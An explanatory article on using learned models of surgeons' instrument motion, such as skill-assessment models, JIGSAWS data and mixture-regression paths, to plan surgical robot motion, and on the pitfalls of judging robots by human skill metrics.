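# Using learned models of surgeons' motion to plan the motion of surgical robots, and the safety questions this raises

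## How surgical skill is scored and how a surgical robot plans its motion

In robot-assisted surgery, a machine holds the instruments, but in nearly all cases a surgeon still controls where they go. In this setup, called teleoperation, the surgeon sits at a console, watches a magnified view from a camera inside the patient, and moves two hand controllers. Robotic arms at the operating table repeat those movements with small instruments inserted through short incisions. The robot also steadies the surgeon's movements and adds a wrist-like joint at the tip of each instrument.

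Some research on surgical robots tries to measure how well the surgeon operates, and some tries to get the robot to do parts of an operation, such as a row of stitches, by itself. Software can now use the movement of the instruments alone to predict roughly how an expert would rate the person at the console. What software has learned about skilled surgeons' motion could also help determine how a robot moves without a person guiding it. This would be useful because nobody can write down a formula for good suturing, but recordings of people doing it well already exist. However, a score good enough for grading a trainee may be a poor guide for a machine that acts on it. Most of the work so far has been done on simulators, phantoms (artificial stand-ins for body parts) and animal tissue.

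### What the robot records

A teleoperated robot has to know where its instruments are in order to move them, so recording their motion takes little extra work. *Deep Learning with Convolutional Neural Network for Objective Skill Evaluation* (Wang and Majewicz Fey, 2018) lists 19 numbers for each hand controller and each instrument arm of the da Vinci, the Intuitive Surgical system that dominates the field. Three give the position of the tip. Nine form a rotation matrix, which describes the way the tool is pointing. Six give its speed, three for movement along the axes and three for turning, and the last gives the angle of the gripper. With two controllers and two instrument arms, that makes 76 numbers thirty times a second, or about 270,000 numbers in two minutes of suturing.

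None of this records what happens to the tissue, so a needle that passes through smoothly and one that tears its way out can leave much the same trace. Newer machines help a little. The da Vinci 5 also records force and aligns it with the video, as *Quantitative Visualization of Console Behavior During Robot-Assisted Radical Prostatectomy* describes for two prostate operations. The data is also hard to get. In one study of robotic stomach bypass, *Objective performance indicators during robotic Roux-en-Y gastric bypass*, the hospital sent its recordings to Intuitive, which extracted the data and returned finished indicators. Researchers without such an arrangement mostly use public data.

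### How people rate skill

Surgeons judged each other's skill by watching long before anyone had motion data, and most scoring software still tries to reproduce a human observer's rating. The best-known rating method is the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS), which a group in Toronto developed in the 1990s. Trainees work through six stations, on live animals or bench models, while surgeons mark them. *Objective assessment of technical skills in surgery* (Moorthy, Munz and colleagues, 2003) lists the seven items of the OSATS global rating scale: respect for tissue, time and motion, instrument handling, knowledge of instruments, use of assistants, flow of operation and forward planning, and knowledge of the specific procedure. Each item is scored from 1 to 5, with written descriptions for scores of 1, 3 and 5. For time and motion, a 1 means many unnecessary moves and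 a 5 means economy of movement. For respect for tissue, a 1 means the trainee often uses needless force or does damage with the instruments.

OSATS also had checklists of steps for each operation. In *Objective structured assessment of technical skill (OSATS) for surgical residents* (1997), twenty residents each took the examination in both formats, and only the global ratings distinguished junior residents from senior ones. Average agreement between raters was between 0.64 and 0.72, where 1 is perfect. That is respectable for human judgement, but any model trained on such ratings also learns from their noise.

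Goh, Goldfarb and colleagues (2012) made a version for robotic surgery, known as GEARS, in *Global evaluative assessment of robotic skills*. It has six domains, again on five-point scales, for a total between 6 and 30. *Concurrent robotic colorectal surgical oncology training within a structured mentored international fellowship* lists them as depth perception, bimanual dexterity, efficiency, force sensitivity, autonomy and robotic control. "Autonomy" here means how far the surgeon manages without help. Most of the list comes from an older scale for keyhole surgery, which had an item for tissue handling. According to *Intraoperative Teaching in Robotic-Assisted Surgery*, force sensitivity replaced that item because the surgeon at a robotic console has no sense of touch and has to judge by eye how hard the instrument is pulling.

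Goh and colleagues tested the scale on 25 trainees and 4 attending surgeons during real prostate removals. Agreement between raters was 0.80. Experts scored clearly higher than novices, but sixth-year residents' scores were indistinguishable from those of the attending surgeons.

Some of these items should be measurable from the motion data. Economy of movement, for example, is close to a geometric property of the path. Other items can't be measured this way, such as how well the surgeon uses an assistant, which can't be determined from the position of a needle driver.

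### Motion metrics

A motion metric is a number that software computes from instrument movement without human judgement. Three recur throughout the literature. In the notation used here, $p_i = (x_i, y_i, z_i)$ is the position of the instrument tip at sample *i*, *N* is the number of samples, and $\Delta t$ is the time between samples (a thirtieth of a second on the da Vinci recordings above).

Completion time is the length of the recording:

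$$T = N\,\Delta t$$

Path length is the total distance the tip travels, which is the sum of the straight-line steps between neighbouring samples:

$$PL = \sum_{i=2}^{N} \lVert p_i - p_{i-1} \rVert$$

Jerk takes a little more explaining. Velocity is the rate at which position changes, acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes, and jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so it is the third derivative of position:

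$$j(t) = \frac{d^3 p}{dt^3}$$

A passenger feels jerk at the moment the driver stamps on the brake. A hand that hesitates, corrects and starts again produces a lot of it, and for that reason low jerk serves as a measure of smoothness. A common way to get one number for a whole movement is to add up the squared jerk:

$$J = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^T \lVert j(t) \rVert^2\,dt$$

Time and path length mostly reflect a surgeon's skill, but they also depend on the tool. In *Evaluating the performance of a new ergonomic laparoscopic needle holder* (Minor-Martínez, Ordorica-Flores and colleagues, 2025), surgeons and residents tied a stitch in a keyhole-surgery simulator. With an ordinary needle holder, the experts took 102 seconds and moved the tip 1.7 metres, while the residents took 304 seconds and moved it 6.1 metres. When the residents switched to a needle holder with a better handle, their path shrank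 by a quarter, though some of that may be practice, since everyone used the new handle second.

Jerk is harder to measure reliably. Differentiating position three times at 30 samples a second means dividing by $\Delta t$ cubed, which multiplies any error in position by 27,000. An error of 0.1 mm in a single reading produces a spurious jerk of at least 2,700 mm/s³, so researchers have to smooth the data first, and the jerk they calculate depends on how much they smooth.

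If someone traces the same path in twice the time, *J* also falls by a factor of 32, so slow movement looks smooth just because it is slow. The usual fix is to multiply *J* by $T^5/PL^2$, which cancels this effect for any single movement and gives a unitless number called dimensionless jerk.

The choice between raw and rescaled jerk can change which surgeons appear smoother. In *Fundamental kinematic indicators predict surgical expertise and clinical outcomes in robot-assisted surgery*, Ueki, Hara and colleagues (2026) analysed the stage of prostate removal where the surgeon stitches the bladder back to the urethra, using 98 operations on the Hinotori, a Japanese surgical robot. Certified proctors (surgeons qualified to teach the procedure) finished in 45.5 minutes on average, against 67.8 for the others, with a path about a quarter shorter. Their dimensionless (rescaled) jerk was more than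 40% lower, but their raw average jerk was higher, clearly so in the right hand, because they moved quickly and speed raises raw jerk.

A careful analyst can handle this when grading people, but it matters more when a robot is minimising jerk, because the easiest way to lower raw jerk is to slow down. Ueki and colleagues also found that dropping the jerk measures barely changed how well their model recognised proctors, since rescaled jerk added little information beyond time and path length.

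### JIGSAWS and the models trained on it

The most commonly used public dataset is the JHU-ISI Gesture and Skill Assessment Working Set (JIGSAWS), which Johns Hopkins University recorded on a da Vinci surgical robot and released in 2014. *Technical skill assessment in minimally invasive surgery using artificial intelligence*, a review of 50 studies, found that 21 used JIGSAWS.

The JIGSAWS dataset is small. Eight right-handed people did three training exercises five times each, and some files were corrupted and lost, leaving 103 recordings: 39 of suturing, 36 of knot-tying and 28 of needle-passing. *Exploring the Limitations and Implications of the JIGSAWS Dataset for Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Hendricks, Panoff and colleagues, 2024) describes the exercises. In suturing, the participant drives a needle into a piece of fabric at a dot on one side of a line and out at the matching dot on the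 other side, four times. Knot-tying means tying sutures around a flexible tube, and needle-passing means threading a needle through small metal hoops. The participants could not move the camera, which surgeons normally do all the time.

Every recording has the 76 motion values, stereo video and three kinds of labels. Gesture labels mark what the hands are doing at each moment. *Human Gaze Guided Attention for Surgical Activity Recognition* (2022) lists ten gestures for suturing, from reaching for the needle to dropping the suture at the end. Experience labels class participants by their self-reported hours on the robot as novices (under 10), intermediates (10 to 100) or experts (over 100). There are four novices, two intermediates and two experts. Skill labels are scores from a surgeon who watched the videos without knowing who was operating and rated six items from 1 to 5. The items are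 a modified version of OSATS that omits assistants and background knowledge and adds needle handling, overall performance and quality of the final product.

The experience labels and the ratings do not agree well. In *Motion analysis of the JHU-ISI Gesture and Skill Assessment Working Set*, Lefor, Harada and colleagues (2020) report average suturing scores, out of 30, of 17.5 for novices, 25.1 for intermediates and 16.3 for experts. Wang and Majewicz Fey, who also based skill levels on the ratings, set the cutoffs for suturing at 19 and 24. By those cutoffs, the average score for experts falls in the novice range, and the average for intermediates falls in the expert range. Lefor and colleagues found that ratings rose significantly with experience only in knot-tying. The choice of label therefore matters a great deal, because a model trained to predict hours of experience may recognise habits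 that come with time at the console but that a rating surgeon would not necessarily reward.

An assessment model predicts one of these labels from the recorded movement or video. Early ones were often hidden Markov models, which treat the recording as produced by a sequence of hidden steps. Each step has a typical pattern of motion and a set of probabilities for which step comes next. Researchers fit one model to recordings of experts and another to those of novices, then assign a new recording the skill level of the model that makes it more probable.

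A simpler approach was to compute a few motion metrics and feed them to a standard classifier. *Machine Learning Approach for Skill Evaluation in Robotic-Assisted Surgery* (Fard, Ameri and colleagues, 2016) used six metrics, including time, path length, smoothness and curvature, to classify suturing trials as expert or novice with 85.7% accuracy.

Neural networks removed the need to pick the metrics by hand. Wang and Majewicz Fey cut the recordings into windows of one to three seconds and fed in the 38 raw values from a pair of arms. The network outputs a probability for each of the three skill levels. Training adjusts its internal parameters θ to make the correct labels as probable as possible, by minimising

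$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i} \log p(y_i \mid x_i;\theta)$$

where $x_i$ is a window of motion and $y_i$ its label. In 2018 this reached between 91% and 95% on the three exercises.

Such figures are now dated, and they depended heavily on how the model was tested. A model that has already seen other attempts by the same surgeon can do well by recognising the surgeon. *Automated Surgical Skill Assessment in RMIS Training* (Zia and Essa, 2017) reports that a hidden Markov model scored 97.4% on suturing when the test held back one trial from each surgeon, but only 59% when it held back all of one surgeon's trials. More recent models use video as well as motion, and architectures such as transformers, but most are still proofs of concept.

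### Planners and policies

An autonomous robot uses a motion planner or a learned policy, rather than any of these models, to turn a goal into movement.

A motion planner works from a goal, a cost and a set of constraints. Suppose the robot has to bring a needle to a marked entry point. The goal is the needle's position and angle on arrival. The cost is a formula that says how undesirable a path is, for instance

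$$C = w_1\,T + w_2\,PL + w_3\,J$$

where the weights $w$ express how much the designer minds delay, detours and roughness. The constraints are conditions that every acceptable path must meet: the joints stay within their range, the speed stays below a limit, the shaft pivots at the incision without dragging on it, and the tip keeps some distance from a blood vessel. The planner then searches for a cheap path among those that satisfy the constraints. Some planners begin with a crude guess and bend it step by step until the cost stops falling. Others scatter many possible positions through the free space and link them into a route. When the tissue shifts, the planner has to run again.

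Every quantity in the cost formula above is also used to measure surgical skill, which is largely why it seems natural to bring skill into planning. A planner will accept a worse value for one term in the formula to improve another, so if distance from a vessel is just one of the terms, the planner may choose a path that passes closer to the vessel if it saves enough time. If a minimum distance is set as a constraint instead, the planner will not choose a path that comes closer than that, however much time it would save, provided the robot's estimate of the vessel's position is correct.

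A policy is a learned rule that takes in what the robot senses, such as a camera image and the position of its arms, and outputs the next small movement. It does this many times a second and may never produce a complete path that an engineer could inspect beforehand. Policies work well for things that are hard to write as equations, such as how thread slips or fabric folds. But unless engineers add a separate check on its output, a policy has only a learned tendency to respect constraints that a planner would check explicitly.

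There are two main ways to train a policy. One is imitation learning, in which the policy learns to reproduce demonstrations, which are recordings of people performing the task. At each moment of a recording, the software compares the movement the policy would make with the one the human made, and adjusts the policy to reduce the difference. This method is prone to drift. A small error takes the robot to a position slightly unlike any in the recordings, where its next movement is likely to be worse, so errors tend to build up. Demonstrations in which nothing goes wrong also contain no examples of how to recover.

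Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. A reward function scores states or movements, and training adjusts the policy to collect the most reward over a whole attempt. The reward function is equivalent to a planner's cost function with the sign reversed. Early trials take place in a simulator because an untrained policy's errors could harm a patient. The method can discover movements that no surgeon has demonstrated. It will also favor movements its designers did not want if the reward function scores them highly.

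*Machine Learning for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Surgical Skill Assessment* (Barati, Ramirez Campos and Doyle, 2026) summarises a scale from 0 to 5 for how much a surgical robot may do without a person. At level 0 the surgeon controls every movement. At level 1 the robot assists, for example by filtering out tremor or by resisting when the instrument nears a virtual wall. At level 2 it carries out a specific subtask, such as a stitch, under continuous supervision. At level 3 it performs longer sequences while the surgeon monitors and steps in when necessary. At level 4 it needs very little human involvement, and at level 5 it needs none.

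Barati and colleagues placed 92 studies of machine-learned skill assessment on this scale. Eighty-nine only classified performance, and the other three reached level 1. Researchers who build assessment models and those who build autonomous robots have mostly worked separately.

### Four ways to connect them

The most direct way to connect surgeons' motion to robot planning is to give the robot a path to copy. This path can come from a motion model, a statistical model of how experts move during a task. The model aligns many expert recordings, separates what they share from what varies, and produces a typical path that the planner fits to the position of the actual needle and wound. This does not require a skill score, but someone must judge who counts as an expert.

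An assessment model can also filter demonstrations. Before imitation learning starts, the model scores every recording, and engineers drop the low-scoring ones or give them less weight. The score then affects the robot only through the examples it learns from, which limits the damage an inaccurate score can do. But a filter that favours smooth, quick recordings may well discard clumsy ones in which a surgeon recovered from a mistake, and a policy prone to drift needs those to learn how to recover.

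Using the score as a reward is a bigger step. The robot tries a movement, the assessment model predicts its skill score, and reinforcement learning trains the robot to make movements that score higher. The model then has to score movements that no surgeon ever made and that differ greatly from the recordings it learned from, so its scores may no longer reflect skill. With enough optimisation, the predicted score can keep rising after the quality of the movement has stopped improving, which is known as over-optimisation. Hendricks and colleagues proposed a motion metric based on acceleration, which rose with the ratings in most of the JIGSAWS data, but warned that maximising it greedily would probably give poor results.

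The remaining possibility leaves the surgeon at the controls and uses the model as a runtime control on the robot's share of the work. In the simplest version the instrument follows a blend of two commands,

$$u = (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{surgeon}} + \alpha\,u_{\text{robot}}$$

and the assessment model sets α, with more help for a hand it rates as unsteady and less for one it rates as expert. Of the four, this one asks the most of the model's speed, since a verdict at the end of the operation is useless. Windows of a few seconds, like those of Wang and Majewicz Fey, are about the right length, and 23 of the 92 studies that Barati and colleagues reviewed showed a model producing its output during a live task. It also makes an error immediate. If the model misreads an expert's quick, decisive movement as roughness, the robot takes a larger share of the control at the moment when the surgeon least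 wants it to.

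## Robot paths built from recordings of experts: the da Vinci study of 2010

In 2010 a team at Johns Hopkins University, which later released JIGSAWS, took recordings of expert surgeons performing three surgical tasks on a da Vinci and condensed the recordings of each task into a smooth path that a robot could follow. The team hoped that a robot could take over the slow and tedious parts of a task and leave the surgeon with less to think about. They then graded the generated paths with an automated measure of skill meant for assessing surgeons.

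### From several recordings to one path

The team first cut each recording into short gestures, called surgemes, like those labelled in JIGSAWS, because whole recordings are hard to compare. If one expert grasps the needle at the first attempt and another needs two, the extra attempt has no counterpart in the first expert's recording. The idea of dividing recordings into gestures comes from speech recognition, where software treats an utterance as a sequence of words from a known vocabulary. Lin et al. had already defined a vocabulary of eight gestures for suturing on the da Vinci.

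Even within a gesture, experts move at different speeds. Suppose two surgeons each push a needle forward by 3 mm. The first surgeon's needle is at 0, 1, 2 and 3 mm in successive samples. The second surgeon hesitates, so the needle is at 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3 mm. By the third sample, the first needle has moved 2 mm and the second has not moved, so averaging the recordings sample by sample would mix different parts of the movement.

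Dynamic time warping fixes this by pairing samples that belong to the same part of the movement, whatever the clock says. It may pair one sample with several from the other recording, but it can never go backwards. In the example, it pairs the first surgeon's opening sample with all three of the second surgeon's zeros, and the mismatch between the recordings disappears. For two recordings *a* and *b*, the software fills in a table using

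$$D(i,j) = \lVert a_i - b_j \rVert + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

where $D(i,j)$ is the smallest total mismatch between the first *i* samples of *a* and the first *j* samples of *b*. Tracing the cheapest route back from the end of the table gives the pairing. This removes the hesitation from the comparison, which is fine if the hesitation was noise. If the surgeon had stopped to check where the needle tip was, it removes that too.

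The team then fitted a Gaussian mixture model to the aligned recordings. Plotted against time, the experts' positions form a long, thin cloud of points, which the model covers with a few overlapping ellipses. Each ellipse represents a Gaussian (a bell curve in several dimensions) and describes one stretch of the movement. The fitting method, expectation maximisation, alternates between estimating which Gaussian each point belongs to and adjusting the Gaussians to fit their points.

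Calinon, Guenter and Billard (2006), in *On Learning the Statistical Representation of a Task*, had used the same kind of model and only five demonstrations to teach a humanoid robot to move a chess piece. They tried models with up to 15 Gaussians and chose one with three, which gave the best balance between fit and simplicity. The three Gaussians corresponded roughly to approaching the piece, adjusting the hand and pushing.

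The last step, Gaussian mixture regression, gets a single path out of the model. For each moment *t*, it computes the position

$$\hat{x}(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_k(t)\left[\mu_{x,k} + \frac{\Sigma_{xt,k}}{\Sigma_{tt,k}}\,(t-\mu_{t,k})\right]$$

with weights

$$\beta_k(t) = \frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(t;\,\mu_{t,k},\Sigma_{tt,k})}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\pi_i\,\mathcal{N}(t;\,\mu_{t,i},\Sigma_{tt,i})}$$

Here *K* is the number of Gaussians, and $\mu_{t,k}$ and $\mu_{x,k}$ are the time and position at the centre of Gaussian *k*. $\Sigma_{tt,k}$ is its variance in time, and $\Sigma_{xt,k}$ is its covariance between position and time. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the instrument's velocity during the stretch of time that the Gaussian covers. The expression in square brackets is a straight line with this slope through the Gaussian's centre. $\pi_k$ is the share of the data that Gaussian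 *k* accounts for, and $\mathcal{N}(t;\ldots)$ is the height of its bell curve at time *t*. The weights $\beta_k(t)$ always add up to 1.

Suppose one Gaussian has its centre at 1 second and 10 mm, with a slope of 5 mm per second. At 1.4 seconds, its line is at 12 mm. The next Gaussian has its centre at 2 seconds and 20 mm, with a slope of 10 mm per second, so its line is at 14 mm at 1.4 seconds. If the weights at that moment are 0.7 and 0.3, the robot should be at the weighted average, 12.6 mm. As time passes, the weight moves gradually from one line to the next, so the path has no corners.

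A decade later, *Artificial Intelligence in Surgery* (2020) described this sequence of time warping, a mixture model and regression as an established way to generate surgical motion, alongside alternatives such as Gaussian processes and recurrent neural networks.

### Grading the path against its own source

The team concluded that the method identified the important features of each task, provided a way to measure how well a robot imitates the experts, and produced smoother trajectories for all three tasks.

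The smoothness is not very surprising, because the regression blends a few straight lines using weights that change gradually. Almost any path it produces will be smoother than the movement of a human hand, even if the recordings come from novices.

An automated skill measure has a more serious problem here, because most such measures compare a movement with recordings of experts, and this path came from recordings of experts. In 2009, for instance, the same laboratory sorted 57 da Vinci recordings by skill level, with accuracies of 95% to 100%, by checking each against hidden Markov models fitted to known skill levels. The path ought to do well on a test like that, whether or not it would make a good stitch.

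The imitation metric that Calinon and colleagues built for their humanoid robot shows how far this can go. For the path of the hand, it is

$$H = \big(x(t)-\hat{x}(t)\big)^{\!\top} W(t)\,\big(x(t)-\hat{x}(t)\big)$$

where $x(t)$ is the path under test, $\hat{x}(t)$ is the path from the regression, and $W(t)$ is large at the moments when the demonstrations agreed closely. Zero means perfect reproduction. The regression path therefore scores zero by definition, while every real demonstration differs from it a little and scores worse. Read as a measure of skill, *H* would rank the robot above every person it learned from before it had moved at all.

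Calinon and colleagues used *H* sensibly, to choose a new path when the target had moved and the robot's arm could not follow the original one.

The same problem arises with a skill measure from a later Johns Hopkins project. *Hybrid Systems for Modeling, Performing and Teaching the Language of Surgery* describes computing a near-optimal path for a task and measuring how far each person deviates from it. Combined with a measure of how consistent the motion is from moment to moment, this predicted skill with more than 90% accuracy on average. Deviation is useful for assessing people because those who deviate more tend to be less skilled. But a robot that replays the reference path has zero deviation even if the path is poor. Outside a standard exercise, there may also be no good reference path. *Computer-assisted approaches for measuring, segmenting, and analyzing functional upper extremity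 movement*, a review that covers these surgical methods, says it is unclear what an optimal trajectory would be in a clinical setting.

The 2010 test can show that the software reproduced its data. If the alignment had gone wrong, or the model had too few Gaussians to follow a tight curve, the generated path would have looked unlike an expert's, and a reasonable measure would have shown the difference. Finding out whether the path is good requires a standard that does not come from the same recordings, such as whether the needle came out at the mark or whether the tissue tore.

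Another option is to have independent people judge the robot's motion. In *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations*, Kenan, Bremner and Giuliani (2026) used mixture regression to teach a simulated robot arm handwriting from 3,142 letters by 22 people. Another 21 people, in a different country, then rated the motion from 0 (like the original font) to 100 (like human writing) without knowing how it was produced. The average was 71.5, with a wide standard deviation of 22.6. The judges were free to rate the robot as machine-like, and some of their ratings did. However, looking human is a much lower standard than operating well, and measures designed for human hands may suit robots badly for other reasons too.

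### When experts take different routes

Averaging also goes wrong when there are two good ways to do something. Suppose the instrument has to get past a blood vessel, and ten experts demonstrate. Five pass 10 mm to the left of it and five pass 10 mm to the right. The average position is

$$\frac{5\times(-10) + 5\times 10}{10} = 0\ \text{mm}$$

which is the middle of the vessel. Every demonstration was safe, but the path built from them is the worst one available. An uneven split does not help much. If seven experts go left and three go right, the average passes 4 mm to the left of the vessel's centre, and clears a vessel 6 mm wide by just 1 mm.

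A mixture model can put one Gaussian on each route, and often does, but the regression still averages the two routes because its weights depend only on time. Both groups pass the vessel at about the same moment, so each Gaussian gets a weight of 0.5 and the formula returns zero again.

The spread around the path can also be misleading. If the experts on each side keep to their route with a standard deviation of 1 mm, the ten positions together have a standard deviation of about 10 mm, which ought to warn a planner that something is wrong. But some versions of the method calculate the spread differently. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Manipulation Skill Transferring for Robot-assisted Minimally Invasive Surgery*, Su, Hu and colleagues multiply the variance of each Gaussian by the square of its weight and add up the results, which leaves out the distance between the Gaussians. In the vessel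 example, this gives a standard deviation of 0.7 mm, as if the experts had closely agreed on going through the middle. A planner that follows the path most strictly where the spread is smallest would then closely follow it into the vessel. The problem did not arise in their experiment, where all seven demonstrations put a tool through the same incision in a 3D-printed model of a patient.

A skill measure like *H*, which measures distance from the averaged path, gives the path through the vessel a perfect score. But a measure based on the path's probability under the full mixture would give it a very low score, because the path lies ten standard deviations from either route.

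The remedy is to let the next movement depend on where the instrument already is, as well as on the time. A hidden Markov model can do this through its probabilities for which stretch of the movement comes next. In the demonstrations, a stretch on the left always leads to another stretch on the left, so once the instrument has started to go left, the Gaussians on the right should get almost no weight and the path stays on one side. In *A learning by imitation model handling multiple constraints and motion alternatives*, Calinon, Sauser and colleagues (2010) combined hidden Markov models with mixture regression in the same year as the da Vinci study. In *Learning from Multiple Demonstrations with Different Modes of Operations*, Bozdoğan and Uğur (2020) changed the regression itself to use these transition probabilities, the most probable current stretch and the previous points on the path.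 A cruder fix is to sort the demonstrations by route beforehand and average only one group.

A model that plans a path to the left of a vessel does so only because some experts went that way. The recordings contain the position of the instruments but no information about the vessel. If a patient's vessel lies 10 mm further to the left, the same path will run into it unless the planner checks the path against that patient's anatomy.

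### Choosing what to automate

In *Human-Machine Collaborative Surgery Using Learned Models*, Padoy and Hager describe a system they built for the da Vinci in which the surgeon and the robot take turns. (Hager had also worked on the 2010 study.) The surgeon grasps and inserts the needle. The robot does only the steps that need large movements but no fine work, which are pulling the thread out and carrying the needle back to the next stitch. A hidden Markov model detects when the surgeon has finished a manual step, and the robot then takes over without the surgeon pressing anything. The console displays the planned path, and the surgeon can correct the robot's motion as it happens.

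The 2010 da Vinci study built its paths by repeated averaging instead of a mixture model. The software aligned all the recordings to a reference by time warping, averaged them, used the average as the new reference, and repeated this until the result stopped changing. The researchers performed the demonstrations themselves, five for each task, so the system did not learn from expert surgeons. That is probably good enough for carrying a needle through empty space. The main benefit they reported was modest. The operator made fewer large hand movements and had less need to stop and reposition the controllers.

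The robot began each learned movement from the instrument's current position, which shifted the path but didn't adapt it to a new layout. According to *Trajectory planning under different initial conditions for surgical task automation* (2014), earlier methods worked only if the robot started under the same conditions as the demonstrations. Knot-tying is hard to adapt because the loop has to keep its shape wherever the thread lies. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes a system that learned how demonstrated paths vary with the situation and could update its path in real time during tasks that emulated knot-tying and cutting soft tissue.

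### Movement primitives and the 2024 suturing study

A dynamic movement primitive is another way to handle this difficulty. It stores a movement as a pull towards a goal plus a learned correction. *Overcoming Some Drawbacks of Dynamic Movement Primitives* (2019) notes that people often use it to learn from a single demonstration. With only one demonstration, the robot can't average two routes and end up between them, but it also copies whatever was peculiar to that attempt.

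In its basic form, the position *y* follows

$$\ddot{y} = \alpha\big(\beta(g-y) - \dot{y}\big) + f(s), \qquad \dot{s} = -\alpha_s s$$

The first part behaves like a spring with a damper. It pulls the instrument towards the goal *g* and slows it down as it moves. The constants α and β set how strong the pull and the damping are. On its own this would produce a plain, direct movement, and the correction *f* bends it into the demonstrated shape:

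$$f(s) = \frac{\sum_i \psi_i(s)\,w_i}{\sum_i \psi_i(s)}\; s\,(g-y_0)$$

Each $\psi_i$ is a bump-shaped function that is active during one part of the movement, each $w_i$ is a learned weight that sets the strength of the correction during that part, and $y_0$ is the starting position. The variable *s* acts as a clock, falling from 1 towards 0 at a rate set by $\alpha_s$. As *s* falls, the correction fades and the spring pulls the instrument to the goal, even if the goal has moved since the demonstration.

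The factor $(g-y_0)$ scales the movement along each axis separately to fit the new distance between start and goal. This is useful for a simple reach but risky for a detour. For example, a demonstration might swing 10 mm to the right around an obstacle and end 2 mm to the right of its start. If the new goal is only 1 mm to the right, the swing shrinks to 5 mm, even though the obstacle is the same size.

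Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Suturing Tasks Automation Based on Skills Learned From Demonstrations*, applied this method to stitching in a simulator. Their robot learned the path of the needle, whereas most earlier work had used the path of the instrument. People grip a needle in slightly different places and at different angles, so the same instrument movement can send the tip somewhere else. With the needle's path as the target, the software can calculate the right instrument movement for whatever grip the robot has. This was easy in the simulator, which always provides the needle's exact position. In a real operation the robot would have to find the needle from the camera image.

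Ten people gave demonstrations from a real da Vinci console connected to the simulator. Four of them had surgical training and had used the system before. Each person stitched at four marked places on a simple artificial phantom and at four more on a model made from an MRI scan of a practice suture pad. The robot learned to push the needle in and pull it out, while ordinary scripts handled picking it up and passing it between the instruments.

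When the robot repeated a stitch at the place where it had learned it, 76 of 80 attempts succeeded. In a harder test, the robot tried each demonstration at all eight places. A complete stitch scored 1, a stitch that missed only the exit mark scored 0.8, one that missed the entry mark but still followed a reasonable path scored 0.4, and any other failure scored 0. Demonstrations from the four experienced people averaged 0.915, and those from the other six averaged 0.742.

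The paper's abstract gives the higher figure as generalisation "on the order of 91.5%", but this includes partial credit and is not a success rate. With the experienced people's demonstrations, the robot completed the stitch in 181 of 256 attempts, or 70.7%. Of the 75 failures, 54 happened while the robot was pushing the needle in. Most failures involved missing the exit mark, which lowered the score by only a fifth of a point but in a patient would mean a stitch in the wrong place.

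The gap between the two groups suggests that the choice of demonstrator matters. Zhou and colleagues judged the robot by where the needle went, which avoids the circularity of the 2010 study, but they compared only four people with six, in one simulator. They grouped these people by experience, which was a poor guide to rated suturing skill in JIGSAWS, though they proposed using skill assessment to exclude unskilled demonstrations in future.

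Newer suturing systems have largely moved from explicit paths to policies that turn camera images directly into movement. *SutureBot* (2025) set up a benchmark for stitching from start to finish, on a silicone pad with real da Vinci arms. *Open-H-Embodiment* (2026) used this benchmark to test GR00T-H, a large model built on an existing NVIDIA robot policy and trained further on medical robot data. Mixture regression is still used where data is scarce. Kenan and colleagues chose it for their handwriting robot in 2026 because the newer policies usually need more demonstrations and computing power, and are harder to interpret.

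## Whether measures of human skill can judge a robot

The 2010 da Vinci team graded their robot's paths with a measure designed for surgeons. The grading was circular, but even a measure from an independent source could be wrong for a robot, because researchers have mostly checked such measures on people. A short path or a smooth movement is a sign of skill in a surgeon, but in a robot it may only mean that an engineer chose a particular setting.

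In *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, Nagy and Haidegger (2022) looked for a standard way to evaluate robots that do parts of an operation by themselves. They found that research groups had not agreed on any metrics, which made it hard to compare systems with each other or with surgeons. This had changed little by 2026, when Shahid, Fatima and colleagues reviewed 220 studies of robots that learn surgical tasks in *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*. They could not pool the results because the platforms, tasks and outcome measures differed too much.

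### Three ways to check a metric

To check whether a motion metric reflects surgeons' skill, researchers first choose something to represent skill, such as years of practice, number of operations or marks from an expert. They then record a group of surgeons and see whether the metric rises or falls with that measure. Nagy and Haidegger considered three ways to do the same for robots.

One option is to judge robots by the same standard as surgeons. But a robot has no years of practice, and one with a fixed program doesn't improve with repetition. An expert could still rate a video of the robot on a form like GEARS, but Nagy and Haidegger thought such ratings too subjective for validating a machine.

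Researchers can also judge robots by the metrics that track skill in surgeons, but this assumes that the same metrics track quality in robots. Nagy and Haidegger point out that nobody has proved this assumption, and that it is plainly false for distance travelled and jerk.

The third approach is to choose a new standard for robots and find out which metrics correlate with it. They considered this the only sound option but thought it impossible in practice. It would need a range of robots, just as a study of surgeons needs a range of surgeons, and they weren't sure what a "population" of robots would be.

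This obstacle looks smaller now than it did in 2022. A policy is software, so a laboratory can train fifty versions on different demonstrations and get robots that range from poor to competent. Zhou and colleagues did something similar in their suturing study, turning 80 demonstrations into 80 learned movements and scoring each by where the needle went. Researchers could use such data to check whether path length or jerk predicts how well a robot stitches, though the answer might hold only for one type of policy.

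Researchers who judge a robot's stitching by a motion metric such as jerk would still need to decide what counts as a good stitch. If they can measure that quickly and cheaply, they may as well do so instead. A motion metric is worth having only when stitch quality is slow or expensive to measure, as when a leak appears days after the operation.

### The metrics Nagy and Haidegger recommend

Without an experiment to settle the matter, Nagy and Haidegger scored 18 metrics using their own judgement. They gave each metric 1 to 3 points for how well it works across different tasks, for its relevance to the quality of the work, and for its clinical importance. They had in mind robots at level 2 of autonomy. These are their scores for the main metrics:

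| Metric | Works across tasks | Relevance to quality | Clinical importance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in detecting objects and estimating their position and angle | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Positioning accuracy of the whole system | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Success rate, error rate, quality of the result | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Force exerted by the instrument | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Reaction time | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
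| Grip force | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Completion time | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Path length | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Jerk | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Peak speed, mean acceleration | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

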